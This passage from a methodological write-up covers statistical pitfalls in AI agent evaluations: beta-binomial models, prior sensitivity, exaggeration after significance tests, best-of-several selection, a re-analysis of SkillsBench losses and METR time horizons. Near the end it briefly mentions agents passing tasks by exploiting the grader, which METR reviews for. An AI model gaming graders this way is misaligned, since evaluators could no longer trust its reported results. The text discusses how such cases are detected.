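Equal run noise is also a poor assumption for tasks A and I. The agent passed task I in all ten runs, so there is little room for a 13-point gain. The log-odds model accounts for this limit. With the rough values above and the same log-odds effect on every task, it estimates gains of about 7 points for task I and 8 points for task A.

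### More variation than the binomial allows

A binomial model with only an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task, known as a *Rasch model*, often fits agent data badly. The usual remedy is the *beta-binomial*, which draws a separate pass rate for each agent on each task from a distribution around the predicted rate. A parameter κ controls how close the draws stay to the prediction. If the predicted rate is 50%, four runs will all pass or all fail 12.5% of the time under the binomial, but 40% of the time under the beta-binomial with κ = 2.

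In their ICML 2026 workshop paper *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek fitted both versions to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of agents using software tools. The beta-binomial fitted both datasets markedly better. Agent rankings hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) reports the same pattern for ten language models that searched for 95 known software vulnerabilities, four times each. The expected log-probability of left-out data was 155 units higher under the beta-binomial Rasch model than under the binomial one, with a standard error of 21. Buran and Čadek are among the paper's authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

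The counts of passes vary more than the binomial predicts because runs of one agent on one task agree more with each other. Researchers often describe such results as extra variation between runs, which is misleading. Simecek and colleagues at one point say that a low κ means less agreement, but their formula implies that it means more, as does their conclusion that repeated passes are more correlated than the binomial allows. Runs probably agree more because some agents are unusually good or bad at particular tasks, which a single ability score cannot capture.

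In a two-arm comparison, *v*ₜ captures much of the same variation as a beta-binomial, because *u*ₜ and *v*ₜ together already give each task its own pass rate in each arm. Adding a beta-binomial would give the model two terms for the same variation, which would be hard to estimate separately. A *t* interval on task differences needs neither *v*ₜ nor a beta-binomial, since the observed spread of the differences already includes any unusual results on single tasks.

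### How well hierarchical models do on small evaluations

Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their agentic example is much larger, with 11,650 results from four language models on the 165 GAIA tasks. They used ten runs per task and tested two of the models at several levels of reasoning effort. Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%, and a beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial model. The example shows that the method suits agent data, but not that its intervals contain the true value often enough when there are only ten tasks.

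Some of the HiBayES priors would also be unsuitable for a small evaluation. The GAIA model gives the spread of difficulty between tasks a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5. The spread in the ten-task example is about 2.3, and the probability of a spread that large under this prior is less than 1 in 100,000. Thousands of GAIA results can override such a prior, but 100 runs on ten tasks might not.

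HiBayES also includes an equivalence rule that is ill-suited to small evaluations. Under this rule, two agents are equivalent if one agent's interval lies entirely inside the other's. If one agent has an interval of 50% to 56% from 1,000 tasks and another has 20% to 90% from five, they would count as equivalent only because the second agent has so little data. It is better to calculate the posterior for the uplift and compare it with margins set in advance.

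*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, from ICML 2026, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three other methods: naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap of single items and a cluster bootstrap. On question-answering benchmarks, the methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates. On an agentic benchmark, the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

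Stability is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy. A method that always returned an uplift of +5 would be perfectly stable, regardless of the true uplift. Priors and pooling reduce the influence of unusual results, which makes estimates more stable whether or not it makes them more accurate. The cluster bootstrap estimate is based on the average across the sampled tasks, so it should change when the tasks change.

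Whether an estimate is biased may also depend on what is being estimated. In an example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average is about 78% if all questions are pooled and about 66% if the two subjects are weighted equally. The pooled figure is correct for a question picked at random from the combined set, though Luettgau and colleagues regard it as an overestimate. A team that wants equal weights can average the two scores without a hierarchical model.

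NIST's comparison provides better evidence that hierarchical models can increase precision. Keller and colleagues used simulations and the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For accuracy on new questions, GLMMs gave similar estimates to simple averages over repeated runs, with narrower intervals. NIST limits this finding to "well specified" models and notes that GLMMs need more assumptions, only some of which evaluators can check. Results from 22 language models also provide far more information about each question's difficulty than two arms of one agent would.

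Two other papers measure accuracy directly. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used a hierarchical model that groups similar prompts, and reduced the average error on benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts by 4% to 73%. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted distributions of task pass rates to five runs on each of 30 AIME tasks. Their 95% intervals contained the reference value from 80 runs for all 20 language models. But the reference value came from the same 30 tasks, while the intervals also allow for the choice of tasks, so the intervals should contain that value nearly every time. They were 25 to 30 points wide, which is realistic for so few tasks.

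### How much the prior decides

With few tasks, the prior on the spread of the treatment effect can change the interval for the uplift. The table shows this for the ten-task example. It uses a simplified model in percentage points, with a flat prior on the average uplift and the run noise fixed at its estimate.

| Scale of the half-normal prior on the spread between tasks | 95% interval for the uplift |
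|---|---|
| 5 points | +5 to +35 |
| 20 points | +2 to +38 |
| 50 points | −1 to +41 |

Whether the interval excludes zero depends on the prior, and the ten tasks provide little basis for choosing among these three. The widest interval is almost the same as the *t* interval, because a simple hierarchical model produces a *t* interval when the prior contributes almost nothing. All three intervals contain the 10-point threshold, so the result for that threshold remains inconclusive.

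The prior on the effect itself also matters. Luettgau and colleagues use Normal(0, 1) for the effect of reasoning effort. In the ten-task example, the effect of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.7, so that prior would shrink it to about 1.0 and reduce the uplift from 20 points to about 14. Normal(0, 2) would reduce the effect only to about 1.3.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measures how removing sections of an agent's instructions changes the cost of a run. It uses only five coding tasks and describes the variation between them as "barely identified". Without a restrictive prior, the estimated variation drifted to implausible values and widened every interval. One reduction in the instructions appeared to raise costs by 22.4%, with an interval from 1.0% to 46.5%, but the interval excluded zero only under the tightest prior, so the paper does not count the effect as established.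 It does count three other effects as established, using 90% intervals, but two of those intervals would include zero at 95%.

Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection that priors are subjective by noting that the analyst states them openly, so others can criticise them. That is a good answer if the analyst chooses the priors before seeing the results and also reports the interval under tighter and wider priors. If the conclusion changes, as it does in the table, the analyst should report that the data do not settle the question. A weakly informative prior makes extreme answers less likely, but the conclusion still depends on the prior.

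The shape of the distribution is harder to check. Nearly all of the gain in the ten-task example comes from three tasks. The package may help on all tasks to varying degrees, as the bell curve assumes, or it may contain one tip that lets agents solve a few tasks and does nothing for the rest. A *posterior predictive check* simulates new data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. With ten tasks, it would probably find nothing wrong with either explanation. Even a model with no variation in uplift between tasks would often pass, since run noise alone could explain the differences. The check is much better at finding obvious model failures in large data sets, such as failing to reproduce the many GAIA tasks that agents always passed or always failed.

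### When a model is worth the trouble

When two arms have equal numbers of runs and the team is reporting one average uplift, a *t* interval on the task differences is enough. A hierarchical model should give nearly the same answer, and if its interval is much narrower, the team should find out which assumption narrowed it. Simecek and colleagues used their Rasch model to compare the strength of ten language models, but they resampled the 95 vulnerabilities to test whether a written briefing about the code helped. The gain was 2.2 points, with an interval from about −0.6 to +4.9.

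A model becomes useful when several agents attempt overlapping sets of tasks, with different numbers of runs and some combinations missing. Simple task differences then waste data or change the mix of tasks, but a model can use all the runs, provided that the gaps are unrelated to the results. It can also estimate quantities other than the uplift, such as how much results vary between runs. NIST found that language models averaged about 83% on two sets of BIG-Bench Hard questions but answered one set much more consistently from run to run.

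Five runs per task are too few to count directly how often an agent would pass 60 times in a row. Tironi and colleagues used a model to estimate this and a related measure of success over up to 60 attempts. On sets of 30 competition problems, plugging the observed pass rates into the formulas gave an average error of 12.9 points, and their model reduced it to 4.8. When there were enough runs to calculate such measures without a model, the standard direct estimates were more accurate than the model's.

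With very few tasks, a hierarchical model is most useful if the team has relevant evidence from earlier evaluations. A company that has tested a dozen skill packages on similar tasks knows roughly how much their effects vary from task to task, and can base the prior for the next package on those results. The narrower interval would reflect real data, but it would be wrong if the new package worked differently from the earlier ones.

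## How selection and a few tasks distort the estimate

The intervals described so far assume that the team would have reported the result whatever it was. But a team may announce only the gains that reach significance, or test several versions of a change and report the best one. Results selected this way are more likely than the others to have benefited from luck, so on average they overstate the true uplift, even if every calculation was correct.

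### Exaggeration after a significance test

Suppose the skill package in the ten-task example truly adds 5 points on new tasks. The standard error is 9.4 points, so a gain is significant under a normal test only if the estimate is at least 18.5 points. Any significant gain is therefore at least 3.7 times the true uplift.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose two measures of this problem. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. The *Type S error rate* is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. For a true effect *D* and a standard error *s*,

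power = Φ(*D*/*s* − 1.96) + Φ(−*D*/*s* − 1.96)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The first term is the chance of a significant result in the right direction, and the second is the chance of one in the wrong direction. For a true uplift of 5 points, the terms are 0.076 and 0.006. The power is about 8%, and about one significant result in 13 would show the package doing harm.

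| True uplift (points) | Power of the ten-task design | Average size of a significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 23 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 19% | 24 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 56% | 27 | 1.3 |
| 26 | 80% | 30 | 1.1 |

The true uplift varies fivefold in this table, but the average significant estimate only rises from 23 to 30 points. A significant result from ten tasks therefore gives little information about the size of the gain. The *t* test in the team's written plan is stricter, because with the same standard error it requires an estimate of about 21 points. It produces fewer false positives, but the estimates that pass it are even more exaggerated.

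To use the table, the team needs a plausible value for the true uplift from outside its own data. Putting the observed +20 into the formula gives an exaggeration ratio of only 1.3, but this assumes the estimate being checked is correct. One outside value comes from SkillsBench, where Li and colleagues found an average gain of 11.6 points on 16 software-engineering tasks. If the true uplift is that size, the ten-task design has 23% power, and its significant estimates average about 24 points, twice the true uplift. Even 11.6 may be too high for coding tasks in general, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between the arms.

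One of Gelman and Carlin's examples has a standard error close to that of the ten-task example. A psychology study reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1. Polls from the same election suggested that the true difference was unlikely to exceed 2 points. If it was 2 points, the study had 6% power, a 24% Type S error rate and an exaggeration ratio of 9.7.

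Exaggeration is common in medicine too. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median clinical trial in its collection had 13% power. At that power, significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applies the same calculation to comparisons of language classifiers. It finds more exaggeration when the test set is small, when the models differ little in accuracy, or when they rarely agree on individual items.

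Reporting only significant results causes the exaggeration, so a team can avoid it by reporting the estimate and its interval whether or not the result is significant. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) says he would not typically use these tools himself because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance.

### Choosing the best of several versions

A team can exaggerate a gain by picking the best of several versions, even if it runs no significance test. Suppose it tests five versions of a skill package on the ten tasks, and none of them has any average effect on new tasks. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so with a standard error of 9.4 points, the best version would show an average gain of about 11 points.

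The bias is smaller if all five versions share the same baseline runs. An unlucky baseline then raises all five estimates equally, so it doesn't affect which version scores highest. Baseline run noise accounts for about a third of each estimate's variance. Without it, the standard deviation falls to 7.7 points and the best version shows about +9. If the versions are so alike that they change nothing on any task, only run noise separates them, and the best version shows about +6.

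| Useless versions tested | Best estimate with independent errors (points) | Best estimate with a shared baseline (points) | Chance of at least one significant gain if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +5 | +4 | 5% |
| 5 | +11 | +9 | 12% |
| 10 | +15 | +12 | 22% |
| 20 | +18 | +14 | 40% |

Adopting the version with the highest score is still sensible if the team has no other information, but that version will probably do worse in use than it did in the comparison. The bias is largest when the versions are about equally good. If one were truly 40 points better than the rest, it would nearly always win, and its estimate would be close to the truth. The winners of the coding-agent screens described earlier led by 1.0 to 6.2 points, and two of the three did slightly worse than the baseline on new tasks.

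Agents that do research can also make this mistake. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six AI models try to shorten the training time of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The false gains may have arisen because the agents timed many small changes and kept the fastest, which means choosing the best of several noisy measurements.

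### The apparent losses in SkillsBench

Selection can exaggerate harm as easily as benefit. Agents in SkillsBench did worse with skill packages on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points, although the average pass rate rose by 16.6 points. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the packages and found plausible causes. Some packages prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure or replaced a better default approach, and others led the agent to a solver it could not debug. But anyone who studies a task's failed runs because its score fell will probably find something that went wrong, whether or not the package caused the fall.

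Zhang and Long tested the losses statistically, using 7,554 of the public runs. They grouped the runs into 1,421 cells, each containing one agent configuration's runs on one task in both arms. No cell had more than three runs per arm, and 219 had only one run in at least one arm. The average uplift across cells was 18.7 points. This differs from the original 16.6 because the data came from an earlier snapshot with more configurations and because the new average weights every cell equally.

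Their shuffling test found no significant loss on any task. After a correction for the number of tests, it found significant gains on 26 of the 83 tasks with runs in both arms. The largest loss, 13.6 points on a task about scheduling exams, had a p-value of 0.30. Of that task's 11 cells, three got worse, one got better and seven stayed the same.

Task results also changed greatly between the two batches of runs. On a task about clustering clouds on Mars, the packages appeared to help by 38.1 points in the first batch and to harm by 28.2 in the second, although the skill files were identical. Of the 13 tasks that had an overall loss and appeared in both batches, eight had estimated effects that changed sign between batches. The batches used different agents, so some of these reversals could be real.

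The score was lower with the package in 169 cells. If the packages had no effect, shuffling gives an estimate of about 328 such cells from noise alone, with a 95% range of 302 to 353. A few packages could still do real harm, because if most packages help, they turn many chance losses into ties or gains and can bring the total well below 328. In 58% of the cells, the agent also failed every baseline run, so its score could not have fallen however bad the package was.

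To measure how much of the apparent harm was luck, Zhang and Long set aside one run per arm in every cell that had at least two. They used the remaining runs to select the cells with a loss, then checked those cells in the runs they had set aside. They repeated this with 2,000 random splits. The selected cells had an average loss of 56.2 points in the runs used to select them and 9.9 points in the runs set aside.

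This is *regression to the mean*. A cell shows a large loss partly because the agent was lucky in the baseline runs or unlucky in the treatment runs, and that luck doesn't carry over to new runs. Similarly, cells chosen only for a baseline pass rate of at least 80% appeared to lose 16.1 points from the package, but only 0.5 in the runs set aside.

The remaining loss of 9.9 points has an interval of 2.7 to 16.8, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the losses. Some packages may harm some agents, but a service outage that affected several runs in the same arm could also produce a loss that persists in the runs set aside. The ratio of 9.9 to 56.2 doesn't give the share of the losses that was real, because the selected cells mix different effects. Of these cells, 26% lost again in the runs set aside and 18% gained, so the data don't show which packages to drop.

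Detecting a harmful package would take many more runs. Zhang and Long estimate that increasing the runs per arm for each agent from three to ten would lower the smallest detectable loss on one task from the 24 points mentioned earlier to about 13. By the same calculation, detecting the largest loss in the original benchmark, 7.4 points, would take about 31 runs per arm for each agent.

### Rules for skipping packages

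If packages seem to do harm where the agent already succeeds without them, one option is to load a package only when the baseline pass rate is low. Zhang and Long tested several such rules on the recorded runs. One skipped the package in any cell with a baseline pass rate of 80% or more. Two others used machine-learning models to predict gains and losses, based on the baseline pass rate, the agent's scaffold and features of the package. A fourth, "best of two", used whichever arm had scored higher in each cell.

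| Rule | Gain over always loading, recorded runs (points) | Same, with labels shuffled | Same, on runs set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip if baseline is at least 80% | +2.9 | +4.5 | +0.1 |
| Model that maximises predicted gain | +3.0 | +6.5 | 0.0 |
| Model that also avoids predicted losses | +2.1 | +5.7 | −0.3 |
| Best of two | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.6 |

On the recorded runs, the first three rules appeared to gain 2 to 3 points. But when Zhang and Long shuffled the arm labels, which removes any true effect of the packages, the same rules gained 4.5 to 6.5 points, so the evaluation method must have created those gains. On runs not used to make the decisions, none of the three rules gained significantly. The best-of-two rule did significantly worse than always loading the package, because it skipped packages in cells that had tied by chance, even though the packages helped there in later runs.

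The apparent gains arise because the rule uses the same baseline runs to decide whether to skip the package and to score the agent when it does. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without the package. It passes all three baseline runs with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. When that happens, the rule skips the package and records a score of 100%, which is 30 points above the true pass rate. This occurs in about a third of such cells, so the rule appears to gain about 10 points on average even though the package makes no difference.

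The rules probably gained more on the shuffled data because skipping a useless package does no harm, while skipping a helpful one in the real data loses part of its benefit.

One of the models also appeared better at predicting which cells would show a loss than it was. Given a random cell with a loss and a random cell without one, it assigned a higher risk to the cell with the loss 88% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Checking only whether the baseline score was above zero achieved 83%, because a score of zero cannot fall. Among cells where a loss was possible, the model achieved 65%, and only 52% on tasks it had not seen in training, so it had mostly learned to recognise particular tasks.

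Zhang and Long acknowledge several limits to their re-analysis. Their snapshot differs from the original paper's final data, 11% of its raw records had no score, and the two batches had different criteria for including runs. They also chose the settings of their rules after looking at all the data, including the runs they later set aside, so those runs were not an independent test. The results apply only to these rules, and a rule that measured the baseline on separate tasks might still work.

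### When a few tasks carry the result

Task design, as well as luck in the runs, can make an average unreliable. Zhang and Long also compared the instructions, graders and skill packages of the SkillsBench tasks, and found three in which the package gave the agent a grading rule or definition missing from the instructions.

In one of the three tasks, the agent has to calculate a distance on the Earth's surface, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own. Three standard methods give 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km for the same earthquake. Only 3,878 km passes, and the method that produces it is specified in the package but not in the task. In another task, the agent has to write formulas in a spreadsheet, but the grader reads the stored results and treats a formula as empty if no program has calculated it yet. The package tells the agent to recalculate before saving. The last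 task is about floods but doesn't define them, and the package supplies the definition.

On these three tasks, the packages raised the average score from 5.0% to 79.6%. The tasks make up 4% of the cells but 18% of the total uplift, and excluding them lowers the average uplift from 18.7 to 16.1 points. New runs would probably reproduce these gains, but part of each gain comes from telling the agent how the grader works. Zhang and Long can't measure that part without rerunning the agents with corrected instructions.

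The gains in the original results are also concentrated in a few tasks. Li and colleagues report that the ten tasks with the largest gains improved by 67.0 points on average. Those ten of the 87 tasks therefore accounted for nearly half of the total uplift, and the other 77 gained about 10 points on average. The 10-point figure underestimates the overall effect, because leaving out the best tasks after seeing the results is also selection.

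A simple check is to recalculate the uplift with each task left out in turn. For the ten-task example, this gives:

| Task left out | Uplift from the other nine (points) | 95% *t* interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | +20 | −1 to +41 |
| B, D or F | +16 | −6 to +37 |
| G or H | +20 | −4 to +44 |
| A, C, E or I | +22 | −1 to +46 |
| J | +24 | +3 to +46 |

The uplift stays between +16 and +24 whichever task is left out, so no single task accounts for the gain. But leaving out J, the one task that got worse, makes the result statistically significant. A team that found a fault in task J after seeing the results could therefore turn an inconclusive result into a positive one by excluding it. If the fault is real, the team should look for the same fault in the other tasks and report the result with and without J.

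Leaving out one task at a time can miss a group of tasks with the same peculiarity. If the team leaves out only one of B, D and F, the other two still raise the uplift, which is only +3 without all three. Likewise, removing one of the three faulty SkillsBench tasks would lower the average by less than a point. If tasks share a template or a fault, the team should also leave them out together.

### Five long tasks behind one estimate

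A benchmark with hundreds of tasks can still have very few that bear on a particular conclusion. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve that predicts success from task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

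In May 2026, METR published an estimated 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The results on those five tasks strongly affect where the curve crosses 50%, while shorter tasks that the model nearly always completes provide little information about that point.

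When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its limit, the agent always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If Mythos Preview's results on the longest tasks followed the same pattern, 30 runs on five tasks would provide little more evidence than five runs, and replacing one or two tasks could change the estimate considerably.

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. It says such measurements could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public models at the time, but could not support precise comparisons. An uplift calculated as the difference between two such estimates would be just as unreliable.

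The remedy is to add long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Confirming a selected result

After picking a winner, the team can run it again alongside the baseline and estimate the uplift from the new runs alone. If the tasks are the same, this removes the luck of the earlier runs but not the luck of the tasks. Among the five useless versions with a shared baseline, the best one shows about +9 at first. If the versions differ in which tasks they help by as much as in the ten-task example, new runs on the same ten tasks would still show nearly +5 on average, because the winner happens to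 suit those tasks. Only new tasks would bring the average down to zero.

The first estimate is a poor basis for choosing the size of the confirmation test. If the ten-task team plans for a true uplift of 20 points, the formula gives a sample size of only 18 tasks. If the true uplift is 10 points, an 18-task test has about 30% power and will probably fail to detect it. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same sequence in medicine, where a second trial fails because researchers planned it around an inflated first result, and others conclude that the finding did not replicate. The team should plan for the smallest gain that matters, which in this example takes about 70 tasks.

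A shuffled-label check needs no new runs. The team shuffles the results among the arms within each task, then repeats everything it did with the real data, including choosing a winner. With five versions and a baseline, it would shuffle each task's runs among six arms, pick the best version, and repeat this thousands of times. The real winner's lead is impressive only if few of the shuffled winners lead by as much. Like the other shuffling tests, this one applies to the tasks in the evaluation, not to new ones.

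A correction for multiple comparisons limits false positives when a team tests several versions or many individual tasks. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with five versions each needs a p-value below 0.01. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method*, which Zhang and Long used, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

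p-value ≤ (rank / number of tests) × permitted share of false positives

Every result up to that rank counts as significant. With 83 tasks and a permitted share of 10%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0012 to qualify by itself, but the 26th smallest can be as high as 0.031. On average, no more than about a tenth of the significant results should be false positives.

Neither correction removes exaggeration. In the ten-task example, the Bonferroni correction for five versions raises the minimum estimate needed to pass a normal test from 18.5 to 24 points, so the estimated gains that pass are even larger. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) argues that analysts should worry less about wrongly rejecting the hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero and more about getting the effect's sign or size wrong. Partial pooling, described earlier, addresses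 these errors by moving extreme estimates towards the average.

Publishing a table of results for every task lets others carry out these checks. The table should give the number of runs and passes in each arm, any excluded runs, and the benchmark version. Zhang and Long could re-analyse SkillsBench only because its creators had released individual runs. Benchmark versions can differ more than their task counts suggest. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used 87 SkillsBench tasks, but only 79 of them appeared in an earlier set of 86, and some of those had new instructions, skills or environments. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those from the earlier set.

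### Errors that no interval covers

An interval around the estimate reflects chance variation between runs, and between tasks if the analyst resamples them, but not faults in the experiment. If a grader rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones in every run, more runs narrow the interval without correcting the error. To find such errors, someone has to read the grader's code and a sample of the runs. METR searches its runs for cases where an agent passed by exploiting the grader, and several people review those cases before it publishes a result.

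The arms may also differ in more than the change being tested, or the baseline may not match its label. Zhang and Long report that one SkillsBench scaffold, OpenHands, usually listed 48 built-in skills. These appeared in 155 of 184 treatment runs that maintainers had checked, and in four of six baseline runs. The "no skills" arm therefore often had skills, though not the ones for the task. For three models tested with both OpenHands and their developers' own scaffolds, the uplift averaged 15.3 points with OpenHands and 20.9 with the developers' scaffolds. The built-in skills may have contributed to that gap, but three models are too few to establish this.

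Even a fair comparison can measure something other than what the reader wants to know. A skill package gives the agent more text as well as better instructions, and Li and colleagues note that they have no control arm with irrelevant text of the same length. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence about skill packages comes from tests where somebody has already picked the right package for the task. In ordinary use, an agent has to choose from the installed packages and may carry over memory from earlier work. *SkillBuffBench* plans to add an arm in which the agent chooses from an installed library, and to run every arm with and without memory.
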